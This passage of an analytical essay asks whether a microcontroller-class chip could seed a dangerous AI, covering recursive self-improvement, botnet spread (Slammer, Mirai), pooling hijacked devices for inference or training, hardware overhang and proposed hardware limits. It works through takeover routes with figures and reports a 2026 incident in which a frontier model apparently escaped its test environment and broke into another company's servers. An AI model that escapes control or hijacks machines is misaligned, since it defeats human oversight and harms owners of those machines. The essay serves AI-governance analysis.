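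The constant factor makes universal search impractical on the chip. A program *l* bits long gets about one step in 2^*l*, so finding it takes about 2^*l* times as long as running it. The chip's largest four-week budget is 2.4 × 10^15 operations, or about 2^51. Even if testing a program took a single operation, the search would get only as far as programs of 51 bits, about six characters of text. A 64 KiB learning program of the kind Cogliati imagined has 524,288 bits. Nobody knows of a quick test for whether a program is a dangerous intelligence, either.

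AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has the same problem. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The exact version is impossible to compute, although its definition fits on one line and might suggest that intelligence could be a tiny program. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for every decision. If *l* is 100, each decision would take the ESP32-S3 about 40 trillion years, even with *t* = 1.

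A program for general intelligence can be very short if it has unlimited time to run, but the short programs that anyone knows how to write are far too slow to be practical.

Evolution produced humans by blind search. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes an estimate that this took 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Even if the chip could create, run and evaluate an organism in one operation, it would need 30 trillion years to test 10^30 of them. Some evolutionary algorithms find solutions orders of magnitude faster than the obvious versions, and some have designed good radio antennas, but Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that designing a spider's brain was far beyond them.

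### Recursive self-improvement

An intelligent search can skip nearly all of these possibilities. Recursive self-improvement is attractive for this reason, because the AI does the searching and gets better at it as it goes. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that people would never need to invent anything else after the first.

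Whether this process would run away depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a few of the neutrons are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

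For AI, Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work then yields a gain of about 20 (counting in powers of two), and adding those 20 units to the next round makes practically no difference.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI research speeds up along with the rest of the economy, and no single AI races ahead.
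- If *k* is far above 1, the first system to reach this point improves very quickly.

Yudkowsky favoured the last case. He argued that human inventions have built on one another for thousands of years, even though people could never use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains. He thought an AI could use its improvements to enlarge or speed up its own mind.

In his account of the fast case, the AI either rewrites its own software or buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware. An AI that stays on a microcontroller can only rewrite its software.

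Yudkowsky also asked how capable the AI has to be at the start. It needn't be ultraintelligent, because natural selection produced humans without any foresight. An AI less clever than a human computer scientist might make up for it by trying many more ideas. But an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, isn't capable enough. Running it on itself just produces a slightly faster compiler that makes the same improvements as before. Yudkowsky's middle guess was that the starting point lies well above an improved compiler and well below a fast version of John von Neumann that could work on many problems at once. He admitted that this guess mostly reflected ignorance. He also thought it possible that an AI can't contribute much until it can do real computer science, just as mice would be no better than chance at redesigning mice.

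The programs that fit on the ESP32-S3 today, such as a model that gives advice on espresso, can't design a better learning algorithm. The chip also has too little computing power to make up for this by testing many more ideas.

### What the chip could do with a competent model

If someone gave the chip a head start by attaching a memory card with gpt-oss-20b on it, the chip would have a model that can at least write and fix software. The chip's arithmetic would allow the model about 340,000 tokens in four weeks. But research also needs experiments, and one training run the size of the story model's would use more than half of that arithmetic. That would leave about 150,000 tokens for deciding what to try, writing the code, and interpreting a single result.

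The chip could run smaller experiments instead. In four weeks, it could train fourteen models the size of the Klingon one if it did nothing else. These experiments might be of some use, since Byrnes believes that human-level AI will come mainly from researchers playing with toy models. But those researchers can run thousands of such experiments on an ordinary PC, and they have far more time to think about the results.

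The chip also couldn't do much to retrain gpt-oss-20b. Training a model with 3.6 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^10 operations per token, so in four weeks the chip could process about 110,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model has already been trained on a good part of the internet, so that much extra text would not make it far more capable.

Cannell argues that retraining takes too much computation for a sudden explosion, even on the largest computers. He assumes that each step of recursive self-improvement means designing a better network or learning method and then training a new system with it, and that each new level takes about ten times as much computation as the last. In 2023 he estimated that all the world's high-end AI chips, fewer than a million, could together do about 10^26 operations per day. If human-level training takes 10^26 operations, an AI that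 controlled every one of those chips couldn't quite get one level above human in a week. If it takes 10^24, the AI might manage three levels. The data-centre figures are out of date because the world now has many more AI chips, but an ESP32-S3 at top speed would need about 30 million years for the smallest human-level training run in Cannell's range.

Cannell's assumption about retraining may be too strict, because a program can also improve without retraining by rewriting its code to run faster. slvDev's changes to the story model's code made it 17 times faster on the same chip, and a gain like that would be useful to a self-improving AI. But the faster program still wrote the same children's stories, and rewriting code cannot change how fast the chip can read its PSRAM.

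An AI might also learn continuously, as people do, and get better at research without restarting its training. The relevant amount of computation would then be that needed for the additional learning. Four weeks on the chip corresponds to about seven hours of a person's experience, using the table's most favourable figure for human learning. People sometimes have a brilliant idea in seven hours, but usually after years of preparation.

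### "Brain in a box in a basement"

Byrnes makes the best case for a sudden jump on modest hardware without relying on recursive self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Its design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet with this design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

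Byrnes thinks people who build AI today make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects abrupt progress once somebody finds that core. He guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, the same advance takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take at most two calendar years, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

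His reason is that language models learn mainly by imitating human text. This makes them useful early on, but he believes it also keeps them near what people already know. A system that learns more like a brain has to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty comes before it can do anything that would attract attention. If it can reach human level, it can keep improving. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players.

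Byrnes expects such a system to need a thousand times less training computation than the language models of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training is 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten H100s running at their peak of about 10^16 operations per second would finish in a little over three weeks, close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. He thinks training might take many months on one gaming card. That is optimistic, because an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years at the speed he lists for it. The card is several times faster with less precise numbers, but his guess probably also assumes that training will need even less computation.

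A microcontroller would need 600,000 to 6 million years. Byrnes's argument is about a basement with a gaming PC or a small cluster, and it gives no reason to think the same could happen on a chip 100,000 times slower.

### Whether the jump would be so sudden

The obvious objection to Byrnes is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it already. His main reply is that the brain works, yet decades of research haven't explained how. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but says they do happen, and gives the example of wheels on suitcases, which could have come decades earlier.

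A better objection, from a comment on the essay, is that before anyone has the complete method, they will have a worse version and run it on far more hardware to make up for its faults. The commenter expects that more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence, somebody with a large cluster will have trained a system that automates much of AI research. People could also combine an early version with language models, which would make the transition smoother.

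The commenter also used AlphaZero, but to argue for the opposite conclusion. They estimated that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's took something like 30 to 300 times more computation. That progress looks instantaneous if somebody has a huge computer ready, but takes months if they have to find more machines. Cannell adds that AlphaZero had 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played vastly more games than any person could in a lifetime, so its quick success at Go was due to hardware as much as method.

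Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's design must have been useful when it appeared. If intelligence depends on, say, twenty separate innovations, researchers might find a few and then spend years on the rest. But people who copy a design don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the first steam engines were much simpler.

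These arguments leave Byrnes's scenario possible, and the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is only a guess. In 2025 he also expected language models to remain research tools and not discover the new method by themselves, which was easier to believe then than now. If AI systems do find it, the search could go much faster than human research ever has, but the discovery would be made in a data centre rather than on small hardware.

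### How long the savings would take

The microcontroller needs a method many millions of times more efficient than today's. AI methods keep getting more efficient, which raises the question of when ordinary progress might produce one.

A millionfold saving is about 20 halvings of the computation needed. The OpenAI figure that Ngo quoted to Yudkowsky, a 44-fold improvement in seven years, is equivalent to one halving every 15 months. The trend that Li cites is much faster, with capability per parameter doubling every three and a half months. A halving every eight months is roughly in the middle. The table shows how many years it would take at each rate to close the gaps from earlier in this section, starting from methods as efficient as the human brain.

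| Saving needed | Halving every 15 months | Every 8 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000-fold (20 human years at 10^11 FLOP/s, fast chip) | 18 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Millionfold | 25 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 26-million-fold (20 human years at 10^14 FLOP/s, fast chip) | 31 years | 16 years | 7 years |
| 260-million-fold (the same, slow chip) | 35 years | 19 years | 8 years |

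To make a millionfold saving in four weeks, somebody would have to halve the cost every 34 hours.

The right-hand column is probably too fast, because Li's trend tracks how large a model has to be for a given ability, not how much computation it takes to train. Engineers often get a good small model by compressing a large one or by training the small one on the large one's answers. Both methods require someone to have trained the large model first, and a chip that has to do its own learning has no such model to draw on.

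Savings that engineers measure on large computers may also shrink on small ones. Byrnes mentions a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved at different rates as computation increased, so the advantage of one over the other depended on scale. A method that saves a factor of 100 in a data centre might save a factor of two on a microcontroller, or nothing. In Hippke's chess experiments, better software helped less as the simulated computer got slower.

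In a July 2026 note, Byrnes adds that the usual account of language models, in which many small improvements add up to many powers of ten in efficiency, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the pattern comes from the models' heavy reliance on data and computation and wouldn't carry over to an AI that works like a brain. On this view, the new method would have most of its efficiency from the start, so the computation it needs would not then halve again and again until a cheap chip could run it.

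Progress could also be faster than past rates suggest, because AI systems now help with the research. If their help made progress ten times as fast, the 13 years in the middle column would become about 16 months, which is worryingly short but still longer than weeks.

### Whether so large a saving exists

All of these calculations assume that a millionfold reduction in computation is still possible. Chess shows that reductions this large can exist, since a program can match Kasparov with a tiny fraction of the computation his brain seems to use. But people spent decades working out the methods and testing them on faster machines, rather than having a program learn the game from nothing on a slow computer.

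Few people on either side of the debate about AI takeover expect an efficiency gain of this size for general intelligence. Cannell, who already doubts it, thinks every year of smooth progress makes it less likely, because researchers will have explored more of the possibilities. A method that achieved it would have to differ radically from everything they have tried, still work for every kind of problem, and run well on hardware that companies increasingly design for neural networks.

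Byrnes is far more worried than Cannell about small hardware, but he doesn't expect programs to beat the brain's own methods by much either. When people propose better ways to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it that way or does something better. The brain spends some effort on things an AI wouldn't need, such as smell, but he puts this at perhaps a factor of two. He thinks differences between neurons and silicon could matter more. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons, exists largely to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals. The 26,000-fold gap already includes his 100-fold reduction for copying the brain's methods directly.

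Yudkowsky is the exception, with his remark about the 286. Nobody has shown that he is wrong, but he was describing a program that a superintelligence could write. His remark doesn't address whether a search run on a small chip could find one.

Even if the saving exists, people are very unlikely to discover it on a microcontroller. A learning method that needed only as much computation as the chip can do in four weeks would take about 30 seconds on an RTX 4090. If its steps had to run one after another, which graphics cards handle badly, an ordinary PC processor would probably still finish within a day or so. Researchers routinely run experiments that long. Whoever found the method would see it work on their own computer, and could then run it for longer, with more memory, and on more machines.

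## Whether a small machine could gain power by reaching larger ones

The seed claim avoids most of these problems, because the dangerous system doesn't have to learn or run on the chip. A small program only has to start there, reach larger machines and make use of them. Small programs have reached larger machines many times, and it took them much less time than weeks.

### Fast spread without intelligence

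On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread across the internet. It was 376 bytes long, so the ESP32-S3's 24 MB could hold about 64,000 copies of it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. After about three minutes its copies were trying more than 55 million addresses per second, and growth slowed because parts of the network couldn't carry more traffic. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed, although the worm contained no instructions to do damage. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

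Many of those machines were servers, far more powerful than a microcontroller, but Slammer used them only to send out more copies of itself. The code that picked random addresses also had mistakes in it, so each copy could try only part of the internet. Every copy had the same mistakes and had no way to detect or correct them.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is closer to the microcontroller case because it ran on household devices, mostly security cameras, video recorders and routers. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues counted 834 infected devices in the first minute and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number then settled at 200,000 to 300,000, briefly reached 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Network operators probably caused part of the fall. Infections dropped by 98.5% on the network of Telefónica Colombia,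 which had the most.

People did all the planning for Mirai. Its operators chose the targets and sent commands from central servers, and programmers rewrote its code whenever they wanted it to infect a new kind of device. A network of 600,000 copies could send far more traffic than one copy, but it was no better at planning.

So a tiny program can reach a great many machines, and weeks are more than enough time. To become dangerous in the sense used here, it would also need a capable model on those machines. It could carry a model with it, create one after arriving, or fetch an existing one.

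If the program carries a model with it, the storage premise applies again, because a dangerous model would have to fit in the chip's 24 MB. With a memory card the chip could carry gpt-oss-20b, but that model isn't dangerous enough. The other two options depend on what the program can do with the machines it has taken over.

### 600,000 small devices working together

Suppose a program took over as many devices as Mirai did at its peak, and each ran at 10^9 operations per second, the top of the range assumed for the ESP32-S3. Together they would do 6 × 10^14 operations per second, six times Byrnes's upper bound for the human brain. They would also have about 14 TB of memory and storage, more than enough for a frontier model.

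Cogliati worries about this kind of pooling. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, he writes that enough networked Commodore 64s might achieve AGI, and that thousands of Raspberry Pis could match Watson, an IBM computer from 2011 that ran at 80 trillion operations per second. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis would match its speed. But the 600,000 hijacked devices together can perform only about as many operations per second as seven RTX 4090s, and they would be much harder to use.

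The first difficulty is memory. Each board has about 14 MiB of flash free, so one copy of gpt-oss-20b would need about 700 boards. The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each board holds a slice of the model and passes its results to the next. Only one board works on a given token at any moment, so the arithmetic still takes about two minutes per token, as it did on a single chip with a memory card. Passing the results along adds 20 seconds if each step takes 28 milliseconds, the median network delay that *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports for people who helped train a model over the internet.

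While one board works on one text, the others can work on different texts. In principle, the whole network could write about 600,000 texts at once, each growing by one token about every two minutes. But the texts would have to be short, because the boards' working memory would fill up once each text reached about 300 tokens. The network would also not work on any one text faster than a single chip would.

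To generate a single text faster, several boards have to share the work on each token. About 30 boards could divide each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers between them, but they would have to combine their results before the model could continue. *Distributed Inference with Minimal Off-Chip Traffic for Transformers on Low-Power MCUs* (2024) describes a way to do this with only two exchanges per layer. In simulation, eight chips ran the small language model TinyLlama 26 times faster than one chip. The speedup exceeded the number of chips because each chip's share of a layer fitted in its fast internal memory.

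That design uses direct links between chips. Over the internet, 48 exchanges of 28 milliseconds each would take 1.3 seconds, and the arithmetic would take about four more. That comes to one token every five seconds, or about nine words per minute, which is more than 20 times faster than a single chip. The network could run over 800 such copies. A copy that needed 30,000 tokens to track down a bug would take a little under two days.

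This is the best case, because it assumes every device replies on time. Each layer runs only as fast as the slowest of its 30 boards, and if one of the 700 drops out, the copy stops until another replaces that board. Devices infected with Mirai dropped out often, because restarting them removed the infection.

They may also have had slow connections, since most searched for new victims at under 250 bytes per second. Antonakakis and colleagues call this a strict underestimate of their bandwidth, because the program often paused its search to do other things. But if the connections really were that slow, exchanging the roughly 3,000 numbers each step requires would take about 12 seconds, and each token nearly ten minutes.

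Experiments with real chips are much more modest. Lu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers*, used up to eight microcontrollers to run MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network that was too big for any one of them. They also simulated networks of up to 120 microcontrollers. Adding chips made MobileNetV2 run faster until communication took up most of the time.

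### Training a model over the internet

Judging only by the number of operations, the 600,000 devices could also train a model. If human thought takes 10^14 FLOP/s, they would need about three years to perform as many operations as a brain does in twenty. If it takes 10^11 FLOP/s, Byrnes's lowest figure, they would need about 29 hours.

Communication is a much bigger obstacle. When many computers train one model, they must keep combining the corrections each one works out. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an extreme example, for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. If the computers exchanged every correction in full after every step, training would take about 5,000 years. Each microcontroller has room to train only about 500,000 parameters, so microcontrollers would also have to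 split any larger model between them and exchange intermediate results for every piece of text.

Engineers have found ways to send much less. Each computer can train alone for a while before sharing anything, then send only the largest corrections, rounded to a few bits. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The participants' machines computed for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The finished model performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

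The project used ordinary connections, but it expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are data-centre GPUs. It combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time.

Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on weaker machines over 40 days in May and June 2026. They used 330 contributors' computers, most with consumer graphics cards, and some machines of their own. They divided the model into seven stages so that no computer had to hold all of it, and compressed the signals between stages a hundredfold. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, training recovered without anyone intervening. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a comparable data-centre setup.

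This shows that unreliable computers with slow connections can train a useful model together. But each contributor's machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit connection and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The graphics memory is a thousand times the ESP32-S3 board's total memory. The training took 3.08 × 10^22 operations, which would keep 600,000 microcontrollers busy for 19 months even if communication took no time.

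A program that hijacked gaming PCs instead of cameras would gain far more computing power. About 100 machines at a time trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4's training took roughly 650 times as many operations. Completing it in four weeks would therefore take more than 90,000 similar machines, which is not many more than the Slammer worm infected.

But efficiency would probably fall at that scale. A rough extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that one common method would need six times as much computation on 10,000 machines as in a single data centre. On that basis, the hijacker would need over half a million good gaming PCs, all running at full power for a month without their owners intervening. The resulting model would be about as good as GPT-4, and anyone can already download better ones.

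Legitimate projects that train models over the internet have also stayed well behind the largest companies. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that their biggest models had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. The gap was closing, because the computation used in internet training had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought it was unlikely to catch up before 2030, because the projects would struggle to gather enough hardware.

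Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, 4,000 times the combined speed of the hijacked microcontrollers. At that speed, a training run the size of GPT-4's could be done in a hundred days.

### Fetching a model

A small program would do better to download an existing model than to create one. The code to download and run one is short, and gpt-oss-20b, at 10 GB, would take about seven minutes to download over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. A program that started on a smart light switch and got into a gaming PC on the same network could have a competent model running there before anyone noticed.

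The fetched model could be too big for one PC, because several computers can run a model together over the internet. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three computers in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, each with an RTX 5090 graphics card. Sending data between them took 56.6% of the running time, compared with 17.8% when the computers were in one data centre. Home connections are typically 500 to 2,000 times slower than the links inside a cluster.

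Through better planning, Chen and colleagues' system produces up to 1.76 times as much text as earlier ones. It does this partly by leaving out computers that are too slow or badly connected to be useful, so it would leave out a microcontroller. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also got faster replies and more output from volunteers' GPUs by choosing carefully which machine runs which part of a model.

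The fourth premise therefore holds if the program can get into a suitable machine. But all of the intelligence would come from the model it fetched. Using a microcontroller to fetch a harmless model wouldn't make that model dangerous. If a downloadable model is already dangerous, anyone with a good PC can run it without a microcontroller, and the danger arose where the model was trained.

The small program could still do serious harm by starting thousands of copies of a model on stolen hardware with nobody in charge of them, even if the model fell short of a dangerous machine intelligence. But it would have installed a model that a data centre had already produced, rather than growing into one itself.

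### A chip that calls a larger model

In the remote claim, the chip only has to carry out commands from a company's hosted model, such as unlocking a door, sending a message or giving instructions to other devices. It doesn't need to take over another machine.

A dangerous intelligence could use such chips to sense and control things inside buildings, and in large numbers the chips could do damage directly. Mirai's operators, for example, used the cameras and routers they had infected to send more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second at a single website.

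But the larger model would run in a data centre, and the company running it could close the account or shut the model down if it noticed the problem. A program might also keep accounts with several companies, or call a downloaded model on somebody's gaming PC, which no company could cut off. Somebody could still switch off the PC, and the chip could then do only what its own 24 MB allows.

The best-known AI break-in of 2026 also began on large hardware. In July, an advanced OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP. People began calling 22 July "Skynet Day", and Logan Graham, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, called the break-in the first true AI safety incident.

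The incident makes part of the fourth premise more believable, because an AI system broke into another company's computers without a person directing it. But that system was a frontier model, which needs data-centre hardware to run, so it had a large computer from the start. The seed claim requires a program to start on a tiny computer and reach larger ones.

### Hardware overhang

A defender of the seed claim can reply that today's models are irrelevant, and that a compact and capable program, if one existed, would have plenty of machines to run on. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a newly found and more efficient AI method could use at once. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2% of them in any one data centre. Gaming PCs add many more machines.

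Such a program could spread very quickly. A 10 GB program that ran well on one gaming card would take about 22 minutes to send at 60 megabits per second. If every copy sent itself to one new machine at a time, the first copy could become a million after 20 doublings, or about seven and a half hours. The Mirai botnet grew more slowly, doubling every 75 minutes at first. A 24 MB program would take only about three seconds to send. These estimates assume that the program could get into new machines as fast as it could send copies. That is a strong assumption, but the Slammer worm did something close to this without any intelligence.

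*It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story that imagines a takeover using only known kinds of machine learning, relies on several overhangs of this sort. Its AI begins in a training run on a large cluster of AI chips. The copy that escapes takes up 50 TB and runs "agonizingly slowly" on the first computer it reaches. The AI later finds a flaw that affects an enormous number of household devices, but keeps only those with enough computing power, such as those with a separate graphics card. At first, poor connections between its stolen machines stop it from training a new model from scratch. The large system later makes small versions that fit on phones.

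The author was trying to make a fast takeover plausible and still started the story with a large computer. The story's small programs also come from a large one, whereas the seed claim is that a small program grows into a large one.

The overhang reply depends on the third premise, that somebody or something can find the program. The overhang would make that discovery much more dangerous, because the program could spread on existing hardware, but it doesn't make a microcontroller any more likely to find the program within weeks.

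## What follows for limits on computer hardware

Most proposals to control AI through hardware monitor only the largest computers, because data centres are few, expensive and easy to detect from their size and power use. Inspectors could not check every light switch that contains a microcontroller. But monitoring only the largest computers would not keep people safe if a compact program could make almost any computer dangerous, so someone has to work out how small a computer must be to be harmless.

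### A safety calculation for computers

Engineers can store uranium safely because the field of nuclear criticality safety lets them calculate what quantity and shape of it would sustain a chain reaction. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati points out that AI has no equivalent field and proposes a function that would do the same job. The function would take a computer's architecture, speed and memory, along with how long the program runs, and return "true" if a dangerous AI could take off on that computer. Cogliati isn't sure such a function could work for every computer, but thinks it would be useful even if it covered only some.

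He sees one reason for hope in the fact that a real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all. The well-known theorems showing that no general method can predict what every program will do assume a machine with unlimited memory. In practice, the memory of a Commodore 64 alone has 2^524,288 possible states, far too many to check. Whether a program is dangerous also depends on the people and machines it can reach, and those aren't in its memory. Nobody has measurements of intelligence comparable to the measurements of neutron behavior that criticality engineers can rely on.

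Cogliati suggests safe ways to start collecting them. One is to find the weakest computer that can play chess or Go at an expert level, which Hippke had already done for chess. Another uses cellular automata, simulated worlds in which each square of a grid changes according to the squares around it. People have designed patterns in these worlds that can run any program and copy themselves, and one takes up only 94,794 squares. Cogliati would give a program the rules of an unfamiliar grid world and measure how much computing power it needs to design a pattern like this. Unlike chess, this would test invention, though in a world far simpler than the real one.

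In the meantime he offers a rough scale. The ESP32-S3 isn't on it, but the table shows where it would go.

| Machine | Memory | Operations per second | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from creating AGI by accident |
| ESP32-S3 | 24 MB with flash | 10^8 to 10^9 | Not rated |
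| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown, but clusters of thousands are probably dangerous |
| IBM's Watson | 16 TiB | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous |

Excluding its flash, the ESP32-S3 roughly matches the Cray-1. But Cogliati counts any disk that the computer controls as slow memory, so the flash counts too, and its total memory is well above the 2 MiB he later called very likely safe.

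A memory card makes the chip harder to place on Cogliati's scale. With 64 GB attached, the chip has about 15 times as much memory as the Raspberry Pi but less than a tenth of its speed. Each machine on the scale has more memory and a faster processor than the one before it, so the scale doesn't show where a computer with a huge memory and a very slow processor belongs.

### How good the reasons are

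Cogliati judges the Cray-1 safe mainly because of its long record without an AGI. By the same reasoning, Watson would also have been safe, since it was twelve years old when he wrote. He anticipates this objection and answers that people have learned more about AI in the past decade, and that nobody would be around to discuss the question on a planet where things had gone wrong. But both answers weaken the Cray-1's safety record just as much. Better evidence is that people have now tried modern methods on the ESP32-S3, and the result was a program that writes stories for three-year-olds.

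He also compares the Cray-1 with a fruit fly's brain, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Evolution has never produced a general intelligence with a brain that small, but scientific ability would do little to help a fly survive and reproduce, and chess programs show that a small computer can do things no insect can.

The verdict on Watson rests partly on a mistake. Cogliati calculates that Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, in under a year. He assumes that Google's hardware ran at 123 trillion operations per second for 57.7 days, but that was the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024. Watson would have needed more than a century. The verdict may still be right, because Watson's speed is close to Byrnes's upper bound for *running* a human-level mind.

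For the supercomputer, Cogliati relies on an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that simulating a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second. Cogliati is sure that the Commodore 64 is safe and that the supercomputer, which is 2.4 trillion times as fast, is not. He says he doesn't know how to narrow this range.

People could cluster many computers that are each below the limit, so Cogliati thinks the legal limit should be at least a thousand times lower than the safe level. If the Cray-1 is at the safe level, the legal limit would be about 8 KiB of memory, and even the Commodore 64 would be illegal.

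A factor of a thousand would also be too small to cover a large botnet. If each of Mirai's 600,000 devices matched an ESP32-S3, together they would have nearly as much storage as Watson and seven times its speed. But adding up the devices' capacities overstates what the network can do, because they have to exchange results over the internet.

### The limits people have proposed

The most detailed plan for limiting hardware comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cogliati gives its limit as 15,840 trillion operations per second, the combined speed of 16 H100s. That number appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025),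 uses a slightly lower speed for each H100, so its limit is 15,824 trillion. It also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small clusters.

MIRI's draft would allow fast computers, but owners of larger clusters would have to keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Cogliati says MIRI would restrict chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, but the draft uses that figure only to define "advanced" chips. Member countries could still trade such chips freely among themselves if they weren't AI chips.

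The limit is 16 million to 160 million times the speed of an ESP32-S3. All 600,000 hijacked devices together would be as fast as about 0.6 of an H100, so by speed they would fall far below it. (Their memory would exceed 1,280 GB, if the memory in a light switch counts.)

Scher and colleagues set their hardware limit at 16 H100s partly because of how long prohibited training would take on that many chips. Their agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

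The limit of 16 chips also depends on what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 is therefore already ambitious, although they say it might have to come down to eight. The limit is not an estimate of the weakest computer that could be dangerous.

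MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and that its limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right thing to do is brake. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what AI systems can do, but people can measure that only after training, when it may be too late.

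Their gamble looks worse if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI. The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, could run about 128 copies of a mind that needs 10^14 operations per second and 10 GB of memory. Byrnes guesses that training one would take about 2 × 10^22 operations. The agreement would require approval for a training run that large, but 16 H100s outside any declared facility could finish it in about two weeks.

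Partly for this reason, the agreement proposed by MIRI's researchers would limit research into more efficient training methods as well as hardware, and would allow monitored training runs to use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of AI that needed fewer specialised chips would probably force changes to the agreement and make it much harder to enforce.

Other proposals allow far more computation than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four give numbers, and MIRI's is the strictest of those four. Two of the others, listed as Miotti and Aguirre, would prohibit training only above 10^27 operations, and would start regulating computers at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second.

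### The thresholds in law

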